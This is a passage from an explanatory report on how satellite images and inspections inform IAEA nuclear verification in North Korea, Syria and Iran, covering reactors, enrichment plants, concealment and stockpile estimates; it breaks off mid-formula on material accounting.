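| Light water reactor | Strong outflow of water, steam and melted river ice | "had reached criticality" (IAEA, August 2024) |
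| Original enrichment plant at Yongbyon | Not stated | "continued to operate" (IAEA, August 2024) |
| Kangson | Buildings and infrastructure like those of the Yongbyon plant | "shares infrastructure characteristics" (IAEA, August 2024); "Kangson enrichment plant" (Grossi, September 2025) |
| New building at Yongbyon | Its size and external features | "similar to the Kangson enrichment plant" (Grossi, September 2025) |

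The IAEA does not attach probabilities to these phrases, so readers cannot tell how much more confident "likely" is than "consistent with".

### Reading the reactors from their cooling water

The 5 MW reactor is named for its electrical output, but its main product is plutonium, which forms in the uranium fuel while the reactor runs. The reactor must shed several times more heat than it could turn into electricity. Cooling water carries that heat away, so when water pours from the outlet, the reactor is probably running.

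Between August 2023 and August 2024, the IAEA counted eleven reactor shutdowns of only a few days and one of up to 26 days, a pattern it considered consistent with earlier operating cycles. Around the end of 2024, analysts at 38 North, an American website on North Korea, saw the full discharge resume after three months (*Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center*, 2025). Three months was long enough to replace the fuel, and Grossi later said the reactor was in its seventh cycle.

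The outlet can show when the reactor runs but not at what power, which matters for estimating how much plutonium it makes. As a rule of thumb, a reactor of this type makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. In 300 days it would make nearly 7 kilograms at 25 megawatts but only about 4 kilograms at 15 megawatts, and the discharge might look much the same. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimates that the 2025 reprocessing campaign separated four to six kilograms, based on what is reasonable for such an old reactor.

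In October 2023, a strong outflow of water began from the light water reactor's cooling system. Operators also pump cold water through a cooling system to test it, so the outflow alone did not show that the reactor was running. During cold weather in mid-December, images showed steam rising from the outflow and melted ice in the river. The IAEA concluded from these signs of warm water that the reactor had reached criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. This is one of the agency's best-supported inferences, because nothing else in the cooling system would be likely to heat so much water.

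The reactor stopped for about 30 days in March 2024 and then ran intermittently, which the IAEA interpreted as commissioning. By September 2025, Grossi described its operation as stable, apart from a one-month shutdown that April. In a November 2026 speech quoted in *UN Nuclear Watchdog Voices “Serious Concern” As North Korea Expands Uranium Enrichment* (Birchall, 2026), he said it had been running since the end of April 2026, after another shutdown.

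Analysts cannot tell from satellite images what the reactor is for. It could supply electricity, but its fuel also accumulates plutonium. Frequent shutdowns might mean that the operators are removing fuel early, which yields plutonium better suited to weapons, or that the new reactor has technical problems.

### Smoke from the steam plant

Reprocessing takes place indoors, behind thick concrete, so analysts watch the coal-fired plant that supplies the Radiochemical Laboratory with steam. The laboratory needs steam early in a reprocessing campaign to drive off unwanted substances, and again later to treat the waste. Smoke from the plant's chimney suggests that the laboratory is receiving steam but does not show why, so the IAEA relies on how long the plant runs.

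In 2021 the plant ran for about five months, from mid-February to early July. The IAEA thought this was long enough to reprocess a full batch of spent fuel and too long for waste treatment or maintenance, according to Global Issues' *IAEA 'deeply troubled' by DPRK nuclear reactor development* (2021). In 2023 the plant ran intermittently from late June to late August, and the IAEA thought waste treatment or maintenance more likely. From late January 2025 it ran almost continuously, and Grossi reported indicators of reprocessing. The IAEA also saw occasional deliveries of chemicals to the laboratory.

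The reasoning is sensible, but it rests on a handful of episodes, none of which inspectors have been able to check. The operators could run the boilers longer than necessary, or split a reprocessing campaign into several short periods. Still, analysts have shown that they can avoid a premature conclusion. 38 North noticed emissions in an image from 3 December 2024 but saw no sign that reprocessing had begun, because the plant had not gone into extended operation. Grossi's first indicators of reprocessing date from about eight weeks later.

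By March 2026 Grossi had stopped calling the signs "consistent with" reprocessing and said instead that operation of the laboratory "was observed" from January to September 2025. Nobody from the IAEA had been inside, though "was observed" could suggest otherwise. The dates are also less clear than they appear, because the Institute for Science and International Security reports that visible signs of steam generation stopped at some point after June. If the IAEA used other evidence for the months up to September, we can't tell from Grossi's phrase what it was.

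### Finding centrifuge halls

Enrichment plants are harder to recognise. They separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium using centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders linked in groups called cascades. A centrifuge plant needs no tall chimney or river outlet and uses modest amounts of power. Analysts have to judge by the building's size, cooling equipment, fences and resemblance to known plants.

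The first enrichment plant at Yongbyon became known in November 2010, when North Korea showed a group of visiting American scientists a hall that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. The group included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. North Korea had installed the centrifuges in a former part of the fuel fabrication plant less than two years after inspectors left. The IAEA, which calls this the "reported" enrichment facility, wrote in its 2024 report that it had observed indications of continued operation there, including in an annex built between September 2021 and May 2022, but did not say what the indications were. This gives other analysts much less to check against their own images than a claim about cooling water would.

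Analysts disagreed more about Kangson, a walled complex near Pyongyang. Researchers outside government publicly identified it as a suspected enrichment plant in 2018. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, argued on 38 North in December 2020 that it was more likely to be a factory for centrifuge parts. In August 2024, the IAEA still called it only a "complex" whose infrastructure resembled that of the Yongbyon plant.

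In September 2024 and January 2025, North Korea published photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, visiting centrifuge halls. *North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Facilities*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, assesses that the photographs show two separate plants, consistent with Yongbyon and Kangson. *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, by Jeffrey Lewis and Sam Lair at Arms Control Wonk, assigns the September photographs to Kangson and the January ones to Yongbyon. By June 2025, the IAEA was referring to the "Kangson enrichment plant".

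That month 38 North still called Kangson a "suspected" facility. This is defensible, because the photographs prove that the halls exist but not where they are. Analysts locate a hall by comparing its layout with buildings seen from above, and two buildings of the same design would both match. But the photographs made the parts-factory theory much harder to support, because nobody had found another suitable building for the halls.

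### A prediction that North Korea confirmed

A new building at Yongbyon was a fairer test of analysts, because they said what it was for before any outsider had seen inside. Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says construction began in mid-December 2024 and the exterior was largely complete by early June 2025. The Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns*, published that August, reported that the IAEA put completion in May. On 9 June 2025 Grossi told the Board that the building's dimensions and features resembled those of the Kangson plant. Lewis and Lair also thought it was probably for enrichment.

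A year later, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim walking between rows of centrifuges in a newly commissioned plant, but did not disclose its location (Davenport, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, 2026). VERTIC, a British organisation that studies how to verify treaties, identified it as the new building at Yongbyon. *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) reports that the IAEA found the plant's layout consistent with this.

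In a report dated 28 August 2026, the IAEA identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant. The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* reports that the agency had compared the photographs with satellite images taken during construction. The photographs also showed centrifuges on two floors, which images of the roof could not show. The IAEA estimated that the plant could hold up to 28 cascades. Lewis and Lair had put Kangson at 24 cascades and allowed for as many as 32 in the new building, so the IAEA's estimate fell within their range.

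This is good evidence that analysts can recognise an enrichment plant of a design they already know, but weaker evidence that they could recognise an unfamiliar design, or centrifuges in an existing building, as at Yongbyon in 2010.

Analysts have also been wrong. In 1998 the United States suspected that an underground site at Kumchang-ni was nuclear, but American inspectors who visited in 1999 found empty tunnels. Beyond Parallel cites the case as a reason not to call any North Korean site nuclear before independent inspectors have been inside.

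### Enrichment levels, output and stocks

Even when analysts have correctly identified an enrichment plant, they cannot tell from images how highly it enriches uranium. Lewis and Lair estimate that Kangson has 3,936 centrifuges, each with a capacity of about 4 separative work units (SWU) a year. The SWU is the standard measure of the effort needed to separate uranium isotopes. The plant's total is therefore about 15,700 SWU a year, which they think could produce about 70 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The same machines could instead make roughly 3 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, a typical level for reactor fuel. (This assumes natural uranium as the starting material and 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in what is left over.)

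North Korea's light water reactor needs low-enriched fuel, so at least some of the centrifuges have probably made it. One plant could also produce low-enriched uranium and send it to another for further enrichment. The Institute for Science and International Security allowed for this possibility, but in its calculations from the photographs it assumed that each plant produced weapon-grade uranium, which the photographs do not show.

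Estimates of the combined capacity of the two plants at Yongbyon and the one at Kangson differ widely. VERTIC puts it at 90,900 SWU a year, enough for about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. Lewis and Lair's assumptions lead to a much lower figure. If all three plants had 28 cascades of 164 centrifuges each, the cascade size they estimate for Kangson, the total at 4 SWU per centrifuge would be about 55,000 SWU. This is probably generous, since Financial News (2026) describes the new plant as the largest of the three. VERTIC must therefore have counted more centrifuges or assumed a higher output from each.

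According to Financial News, the IAEA said it could not confirm how many centrifuges the new plant has, how well they perform or how much of the time they run. In April 2026, before the photographs appeared, Grossi said any increase in production was "not easy to calculate" without a visit, as quoted in Dawn's *North Korea boosting ability to make nuclear arms*. He also estimated the whole arsenal at a few dozen warheads. Such an estimate requires assumptions about past production and how much material goes into each weapon.

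Stocks of nuclear material are just as hard to check by satellite. A few kilograms of plutonium fit into a small container that could be driven to any building in the country. Open Nuclear Network (2026), a research group in Vienna, lists current inventories and the condition of equipment among the things poorly documented outside North Korea. The IAEA faced a similar problem in Iran in 2025, when it lost access to a stock of highly enriched uranium that it could previously measure.

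Images also cannot show that the list of plants is complete. In 2025 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said that the North was operating four enrichment facilities, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) names Kusong as a suspected location alongside Yongbyon and Kangson. Grossi named only Yongbyon and Kangson in his Board statements of September 2025 and November 2026. The IAEA may doubt the evidence for further sites, or it may have evidence that it does not consider strong enough to publish.

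Images are better at dating construction. Grossi told the Board in November 2026 that North Korea had begun another extension to the original Yongbyon enrichment plant in mid-September and finished the outside by late October. He did not say that the extension contained centrifuges. At Kangson, the outside of an annex was complete in April 2024, but the IAEA saw no indications of enrichment inside it until January 2026, 21 months later.

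## Syria's reactor at Dair Alzour, identified after it was destroyed

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed an unfinished nuclear reactor that Syria had never declared. It stood near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, at a site the IAEA calls Dair Alzour and others often call Al Kibar. The IAEA had employed its own image analysts for most of the reactor's construction, but other governments told the agency about it only after the attack. Unlike at Yongbyon, the analysts had no earlier inspections to guide their search.

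### Six years of construction

The IAEA's November 2008 report to its Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic*, puts the start of construction between 26 April and 4 August 2001, presumably the dates of the last image without building work and the first image with it. Later images show construction continuing until August 2007, the month before the attack.

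Syria had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which it should have given the IAEA design information about the reactor. It had no Additional Protocol, but one might not have exposed the site, because a state that hides a reactor is unlikely to list its buildings.

Israel said nothing officially after the strike, and Syria said little. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research organisation, the explanation came mainly from leaks by Israeli and American officials. The officials said that North Korea had helped Syria build a copy of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, and that Israel believed the copy was for making plutonium. In October 2007 the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images of the site and cautiously supported this account.

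The IAEA received the allegation from governments in April 2008, more than seven months after the strike. A later report, IAEA (2009), gives the month as May. The governments alleged that the reactor had not yet started operating and contained no nuclear material. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the attack until March 2018.

By April 2008 little was left to inspect. The first commercial image the IAEA could obtain from after the bombing was taken on 24 October 2007, 48 days later, and shows that Syria had already cleared and levelled much of the site. The IAEA had to use images from member states to study the ruins. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its Director General, called the lack of commercial images from those weeks "regrettable and indeed baffling", as quoted in Scoop's *UN Nuclear Inspector Calls On Syria, Israel To Fully Cooperate*. The gap may have an innocent explanation, because satellite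 companies mostly take sharp images to order, and few customers had a reason to request any of this site before news of its location spread.

### What the older images showed

Archived images let the IAEA study the building as it looked before the attack. From above it was a plain box, about 47 metres on each side. But images from before and just after the attack indicated that it might have had underground levels. They also showed a containment structure similar in size and layout to a reactor's biological shield, the thick barrier that protects workers from radiation. The IAEA judged the building large enough for the equipment of the alleged reactor, which would have produced 25 megawatts of heat.

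A reactor of that size needs a lot of cooling water. The required flow is

m = P / (c × ΔT)

where m is the mass of water per second, P the heat to remove, c the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, and ΔT the rise in the water's temperature. If the water warms by 10 degrees, 25 megawatts requires about 600 litres a second. Syria had a pumping station on the Euphrates, and the IAEA concluded after inspecting it that its capacity was adequate for the reactor. This fits the allegation but does not prove it, since farms along the river also need large pumps for irrigation.

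The building lacked the usual outward signs of a reactor. It had no tall ventilation stack, and no cooling tower because the river could carry away the heat. American intelligence officials said in April 2008 that Syria had added thin outer walls and a second roof, which hid the resemblance to the reactor building at Yongbyon. The officials were defending their own identification, so their account should be read with some caution, but it would explain why images taken during construction were more informative than later ones.

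The IAEA also used images to monitor three other locations that some governments had linked to the reactor. It asked Syria for access to them on 2 May 2008. Images showed that somebody landscaped the ground and took away large containers shortly afterwards. The IAEA accepted that this might have had nothing to do with Dair Alzour. The timing was suspicious, but no image could show what was in the containers.

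### The visit of June 2008 and the uranium particles

On 23 June 2008 Syria let inspectors enter all the remaining buildings at Dair Alzour and take environmental samples. It insisted that the site was military. It argued that a reactor would have been impossible there because the area had an unreliable electricity supply and too little treated water, and Syria had too few specialists. However, the inspectors saw enough electrical capacity to run the pumps. Syria supplied no documents to show what the destroyed building had been for.

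Laboratories found particles of natural uranium in the samples and concluded that they had been chemically processed. Syria replied that the uranium must have come from the Israeli missiles. This explanation was weak because the uranium in some munitions is depleted, meaning that it has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. The Arms Control Association, an American group that follows arms treaties, reported that, according to a senior UN official, the laboratories had found no particles of depleted uranium.

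Syria also objected that one sample contained only three particles and that four others taken within 30 metres contained none. This was a fairer point, although the IAEA described the total number of particles as significant. The particles were also slightly at odds with the allegation, because the governments making it had said that no nuclear material had entered the reactor. However, equipment or clothing from another site could have carried the particles there.

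Samples from the rubble might have helped settle the matter, but Syria said it had disposed of the debris, according to the IAEA's 2010 report under the same title. Syria did not let inspectors return to Dair Alzour or visit the three other locations, and it declined to discuss the satellite images. Governments had supplied some of these images, and the IAEA had needed their permission before showing those to Syria. Commercial images would largely have avoided this restriction.

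### How the IAEA reached "very likely"

In November 2008 the IAEA said the building resembled a reactor but that it could not rule out a non-nuclear purpose. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor and that Syria should have declared it. Inspectors had not returned to the site in between, so the stronger conclusion must have come from further analysis and other information, including Syria's attempts to buy equipment.

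The IAEA had good grounds for this conclusion, even though each piece of evidence had another possible explanation. The pumps could have supplied farms, a military workshop could have occupied a large box-shaped building, and some of the equipment had ordinary industrial uses. These explanations were much less likely to all be true at a site with processed uranium, where the government removed the remains of the building and refused to provide any documents about it.

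In June 2011 the Board of Governors voted to find Syria in non-compliance for building the reactor without declaring it, and to report the matter to the UN Security Council. The IAEA still could not say what the three other locations were for.

### What inspectors found from 2024 onwards

In June 2024, sixteen years after the IAEA first asked to visit, Syria allowed inspectors into two of the three locations, according to the IAEA's 2024 report. They visited the third in October, two months before President Bashar al-Assad was overthrown. The IAEA's 2025 report says that samples from one location still contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step towards making fuel.

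In a letter of 17 July 2026, the new government declared a further location, which the agency had not found by itself, and invited inspectors to visit. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there. *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, says that 55 tonnes were in 8,808 fuel rods and the other 18 were scrap and waste. The reactor at Yongbyon holds about 8,000 rods, so these rods were enough to fill a reactor of the same design.

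In a confidential report of 1 September 2026, the IAEA found that the former authorities had failed to declare the reactor, a fuel fabrication plant and the fuel store. It also found that one of the three locations from 2008 had been used for uranium conversion, fuel fabrication or both, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The other two had stored construction material. The governments that named the three locations in 2008 were therefore right to connect them with the reactor, although images alone had not revealed their purpose.

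Excavation at Dair Alzour also produced direct evidence of the reactor. On 29 August 2026 inspectors saw newly uncovered cooling infrastructure, which the IAEA said was "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor". At least part of this equipment was therefore underground by 2026, though Syria may have buried some of it after the strike. Al-Monitor (2026) reported Grossi as saying that the reactor "was almost completed" and that the former authorities had very possibly set off explosions to obstruct an investigation.

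On 9 September 2026 the Board unanimously ended its finding of non-compliance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear* (2026). The Board also encouraged Syria to continue the excavation and asked Grossi to keep reporting on the work.

Nothing in the IAEA's accounts indicates that satellite images led inspectors to the fuel. Uranium is so dense that 73 tonnes of solid metal would fill less than 4 cubic metres, and even as rods and scrap, which take up more room, it would fit in an ordinary building. Two Israeli officials said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that nuclear material from the reactor project was at a place called Site 99, which Israel had been watching closely for two years. As Ynet points out, the IAEA's report does not identify the declared location as Site 99. If they are the same place, Israel was once again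 watching a site that Syria had not yet declared to the IAEA.

### Why the IAEA missed the building

The IAEA had no suitable images from the seven weeks after the strike, but a lack of available images does not explain why it failed to identify the reactor in the years before. In October 2007, the American company GeoEye released an image that one of its satellites had taken in September 2003, when construction of the main building was already well under way. Whether the IAEA bought any image of the site before the attack is not public, and an analyst would have needed a reason to order one from a company's archive.

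There is no sign that IAEA analysts examined the building at Dair Alzour before the strike and misjudged it. Concealment may have made it harder to recognise, but does not explain why nobody was studying it. An analyst who came across the site in 2005 would have seen a large, box-shaped building and a pumping station on the river, and could reasonably have moved on. Even in November 2008, when the IAEA had an allegation, a visit and uranium particles to consider, it did not rule out a non-nuclear purpose.

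The best-supported explanation is that the IAEA had no reason to look there. Syria had declared nothing at the site, so analysts had no site map to compare with satellite images, and the governments that suspected a reactor had not told the agency. Information about Syrian purchases might have suggested that the country was building a reactor, but not necessarily where.

Searching all of Syria would have been expensive. The country covers about 185,000 square kilometres. At 15 dollars per square kilometre, roughly the cheapest current price for commercial images, covering it once would cost nearly 2.8 million dollars, almost twice what Andersson proposed as a whole year's budget for the imagery unit. Somebody would then have had to examine every large building in the country, and repeat the work to catch new ones. (Searching for undeclared data centres raises the same problem, with different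 odds.)

Within about seven months of receiving the site's location, the IAEA had dated the start of construction to a 100-day period, compared the building's structure with a reactor's and documented changes at three related sites. It could do this because satellites had photographed the area years before anyone at the agency knew that it mattered. An archive lets analysts see a site before a state put up outer walls, covered a basement or cleared away rubble. The lack of images from the missing weeks after the strike was a serious loss because analysts cannot go back and take them.

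Archived images also could not make up for the delay in telling the IAEA. Israel had shared its evidence with the United States by the spring of 2007, while the building was still standing. ElBaradei complained in his 2008 report that both the bombing and the late information had severely hampered the agency. The two governments may have feared that a request for access would warn Syria, and Syria could have refused it, as North Korea did in 1993. But even then, the IAEA would have had time to order new images of the intact building and question Syria before the evidence was gone.

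## Iran, from Natanz to the sites bombed in 2025

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile told reporters in Washington that Iran was secretly building a nuclear site near the town of Natanz. The IAEA received this tip much earlier in the site's life than the one about Dair Alzour. The builders had not finished covering the main halls with earth, so satellites could still photograph them, and inspectors arrived six months after the tip.

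### Natanz in 2002

The group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, also named a plant at Arak for making heavy water, which some reactors need. It described Natanz as a plant for nuclear fuel and did not mention centrifuges. American intelligence reportedly knew about Natanz already, but the IAEA could raise a public claim with Iran without revealing any government's secret sources. Mohamed ElBaradei did so in September 2002, when he met the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. They planned a visit for October, but it did not take place until February 2003.

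In the meantime, the Institute for Science and International Security found commercial satellite images of the two sites and published them in December 2002. The images of Natanz showed very large halls under construction below ground level, which the institute thought were probably for centrifuges. An American government spokesman pointed out that the builders were already burying some of the structures. Within about two years, little except earth was visible above the halls.

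The images could not show that the halls were for enrichment, because an army might bury an ammunition store or a command post in the same way. Iran confirmed their purpose when ElBaradei visited on 21 February 2003, telling him that it was building two enrichment plants. The pilot plant already had over 100 of its roughly 1,000 planned centrifuges in place, and the other, much larger plant was meant to hold more than 50,000.

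Inspectors later wiped surfaces at the pilot plant and found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran had said that it had not enriched any uranium and had developed its centrifuges by itself. It now said that the particles had arrived on centrifuge parts from abroad. The IAEA's later analysis largely supported this explanation, so the samples had revealed a foreign supply network that satellite images could not have shown.

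The rules at the time may not have required Iran to report the larger plant yet. Code 3.1 of the detailed arrangements under a safeguards agreement sets deadlines for reporting new facilities. It normally required design information 180 days before a facility was due to receive nuclear material. Iran had a weaker case for not reporting the pilot plant, which received its first uranium about four months after the visit. In 2003 Iran accepted a modified version of the code, under which a state must report a facility as soon as it decides to build it. According to the IAEA's report to the Board of 27 February 2026, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, Iran stopped applying the modified version in February 2021. Iran is the only state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not apply it.

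### Parchin, 2012 to 2015

The IAEA investigated Iran's hidden nuclear work from 2002 to 2015, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). One of the hardest questions concerned Parchin, a large military complex south-east of Tehran.

Other governments had told the IAEA that Iran installed a large steel chamber at Parchin in 2000 to contain tests with conventional explosives. Weapons designers use such tests to study how an explosive charge compresses metal, without causing a nuclear explosion. Inspectors had visited other buildings at Parchin twice in 2005 and found nothing relevant. The IAEA did not identify the building that supposedly held the chamber until March 2011. It asked for access in early 2012, and Iran refused.

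Images from February 2005 to January 2012 showed almost no activity around the building. This changed soon after the request. In November 2012 the IAEA told its Board that images had since shown:

- large amounts of liquid running out of the building over a long period;
- the removal of pipes from its outside;
- the demolition of five other buildings or structures and the perimeter fence;
- changes to the electricity and water supply;
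- covers over the building and one of its neighbours;
- the removal of earth across 25 hectares, with new earth put in its place.

By the following spring, Iran had levelled most of the ground and laid asphalt over much of it.

Iran called the allegation of nuclear work at Parchin baseless and said the earth-moving was for road construction. Roadworks could explain the lorries and displaced soil, but hardly the liquid running out of a building or the covers over its roof. The timing also made Iran's explanation less plausible. If the work had been equally likely to begin in any month from 2005 to 2012, there would have been about a 3 per cent chance of it beginning in the three months after the request. But this suggests only that Iran was reacting to the request, and it may have wanted to hide military secrets unrelated to nuclear weapons from foreign inspectors.

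Experts disagreed about whether Iran was removing evidence. Robert Kelley, who had directed IAEA inspections in Iraq, thought the pattern of earth-moving did not fit an attempt to get rid of uranium traces. The dispute was hard to resolve from images because both sides saw the same earth-moving and disagreed about the reason for it.

In July 2015, alongside its nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran agreed with the IAEA on steps to answer the remaining questions. That September, Iranian technicians took samples at the building while the IAEA monitored them by camera. Critics objected that the agency's own inspectors would normally take the samples. On 20 September Yukiya Amano, then Director General, entered the building. He saw no chamber but did see signs of recent refurbishment.

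The laboratories found two particles of natural uranium that seemed to have been chemically processed. In its final assessment of December 2015, the IAEA considered two particles too few to show that nuclear material had been used there. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The IAEA replied that neither the samples nor the satellite images supported this, and that images indicated a large cylindrical object at the location in the summer of 2000. It also said that Iran's alterations had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened.

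The images gave the IAEA good reason to doubt Iran's account and a dated record of how the site had changed, but they could not replace samples from the building as it was in 2011. More broadly, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. It had no credible indications of such work after 2009. The Board closed its consideration of the matter that December.

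Some analysts think the discussion closed too early. Israel seized part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. *Taleghan 2*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, cites documents from the archive as evidence of past weapons work at two Parchin buildings, Taleghan 1 and Taleghan 2. The institute identifies Taleghan 1 as the building Amano entered. It says Iran still has not answered the IAEA's questions about the sites, and it wants the agency to reopen the discussion.

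### Which inspections have resumed since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared locations. The same day Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran that day. On 22 June the United States attacked three nuclear facilities. The IAEA stopped inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all inspectors for safety reasons.

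Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. The IAEA confirmed that the June attacks had left 13 of them unaffected and assessed that eight others had been hit. It could not tell what had happened to the remaining one, the new plant at Isfahan. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in August 2025 and later to other unaffected sites. By late February 2026 they had visited 12 of the 13 unaffected facilities. The thirteenth was a power plant in the early stages of construction, with no nuclear material. They had not entered any of the eight damaged facilities or the new plant at Isfahan.

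On 28 February 2026, the day after that report, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped once more. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), dated 4 June, records one inspection since the attack, at Bushehr. Iran then allowed no access to any nuclear facility before the Board's September meeting, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

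Inspectors were back at Bushehr in September and October. The IAEA kept notifying Iran of inspections planned elsewhere, but Iran did not let inspectors into any of those places, according to the agency's latest report, dated 13 November 2026 and published in a Persian version by the news site Tabnak. Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*).

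So the IAEA has regained access only to a power plant. Inspecting the plant matters for safeguards because spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, but it reveals nothing about the highly enriched uranium or the centrifuges. Before June 2025, the IAEA had inspected sites in Iran almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026).

### What the IAEA sees at the bombed sites

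The IAEA still monitors the damaged sites using commercial satellite images, which it can do as long as companies keep selling them. On 6 February 2026 it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. It asked to inspect the tunnels and check the stock. Iran replied the same day that the attacks made normal safeguards "untenable".

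The table shows what the IAEA reported in February and June about the three sites where Iran had its enrichment plants or stored enriched uranium.

| Site | What images showed | What the IAEA could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Activity at the site (by February 2026); damage to the main enrichment plant's entrance buildings (3 March 2026) and later to non-nuclear buildings | What the activity was for, and the condition of the plants and material inside |
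| Fordow | Activity at the site (by February 2026) | What the activity was for, and the condition of the plant and material inside |
| Isfahan tunnels | Regular vehicle traffic around the entrance (February 2026) | What the vehicles carried, and how much uranium was still there |

The images are most useful for assessing damage. On 27 March 2026 Iran reported an attack on its heavy water plant at Khondab, near Arak, and two days later the IAEA could see severe damage there. It also located a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. In both cases, the images let the IAEA check Iran's account without sending anyone into a war zone.

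The condition of a tunnel is much harder to judge. The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026) describes the Isfahan complex as the only target that appears to have escaped serious damage in June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites Five Months After the* (2025) calls it heavily damaged. The two descriptions may not conflict as much as they seem to, because a bomb can collapse a tunnel's entrance and leave the chambers behind it intact, but outsiders cannot determine the chambers' condition from images of the hillside.

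According to press coverage in November, IAEA chief Rafael Grossi said in October 2026 that there were no indications Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged nuclear facilities. The activity his staff saw in February is consistent with this, since workers could have been clearing rubble or covering holes. His statement does not rule out rebuilding somewhere else.

One possible place is a mountain south of Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes two tunnel complexes there, using images from September 2025. Construction was continuing at the newer one, which the institute did not consider operational as of June 2025. At the older one, workers were strengthening the entrances. The institute asked whether Iran had moved valuable equipment or material inside, but did not claim that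 it had. Iran could have reason to strengthen the entrances whether the tunnels held uranium or were empty and intended for later use.

Iran has declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the IAEA said in its November report that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. This is the reverse of Dair Alzour, where the IAEA had images of a building but no declaration. Diplomats told Reuters they believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnel complex, and the Institute for Science and International Security reached the same view. If they are right, more satellite images of Isfahan are unlikely to help much, because the plant has no exterior of its own to recognise.

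### Why images cannot account for the uranium

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. Its inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this. The agency estimated the other 8 kilograms from information Iran supplied and from the plants' past operation.

The agency's yardstick for one weapon is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It calls this a significant quantity, meaning roughly the amount with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can no longer be ruled out. At 60 per cent enrichment, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is contained in

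25 / 0.60 ≈ 42 kilograms of uranium.

Iran's stock was therefore about ten and a half significant quantities. Grossi has said that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, but that this does not mean Iran has a bomb, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The significant quantity is an approximate measure, because some uranium-235 is left behind during further enrichment and the amount a weapon needs depends on its design.

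In March 2026 Grossi said that Isfahan had held a little more than 200 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium at the last inspection, nearly five significant quantities. He believed that it was still there and that there was also some at Natanz. He argued that neither the IAEA nor others watching Isfahan by satellite and other means had seen movement suggesting a transfer. This is reasonable evidence against a transfer involving many lorries and guards, but weaker evidence against a small one, because the material takes up so little space.

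Iran stored the uranium as uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. In this form, the whole 60 per cent stock would weigh about 650 kilograms and, as a solid, fill roughly 130 litres, less than many bathtubs hold. The cylinders take up more room, and operators have to keep them apart to prevent an accidental chain reaction, but a few lorries could carry them all. An 8-metre lorry is 16 pixels long in an image with a resolution of 50 centimetres, so an analyst can recognise it but can't see what is under its roof.

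The satellite would also have to take its image at the right moment. If it takes one clear image of the entrance each day, and loading the lorries takes two hours at a random time, the chance that the image shows the loading is 2/24, or about 8 per cent. Iran could lower that chance by working at night or when it knows that no satellite is overhead. Radar satellites work in the dark, but they cannot show what is inside a mountain or a closed lorry.

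Even an image of every vehicle would not give the IAEA what it needs for its accounts. Inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF) at a facility as

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

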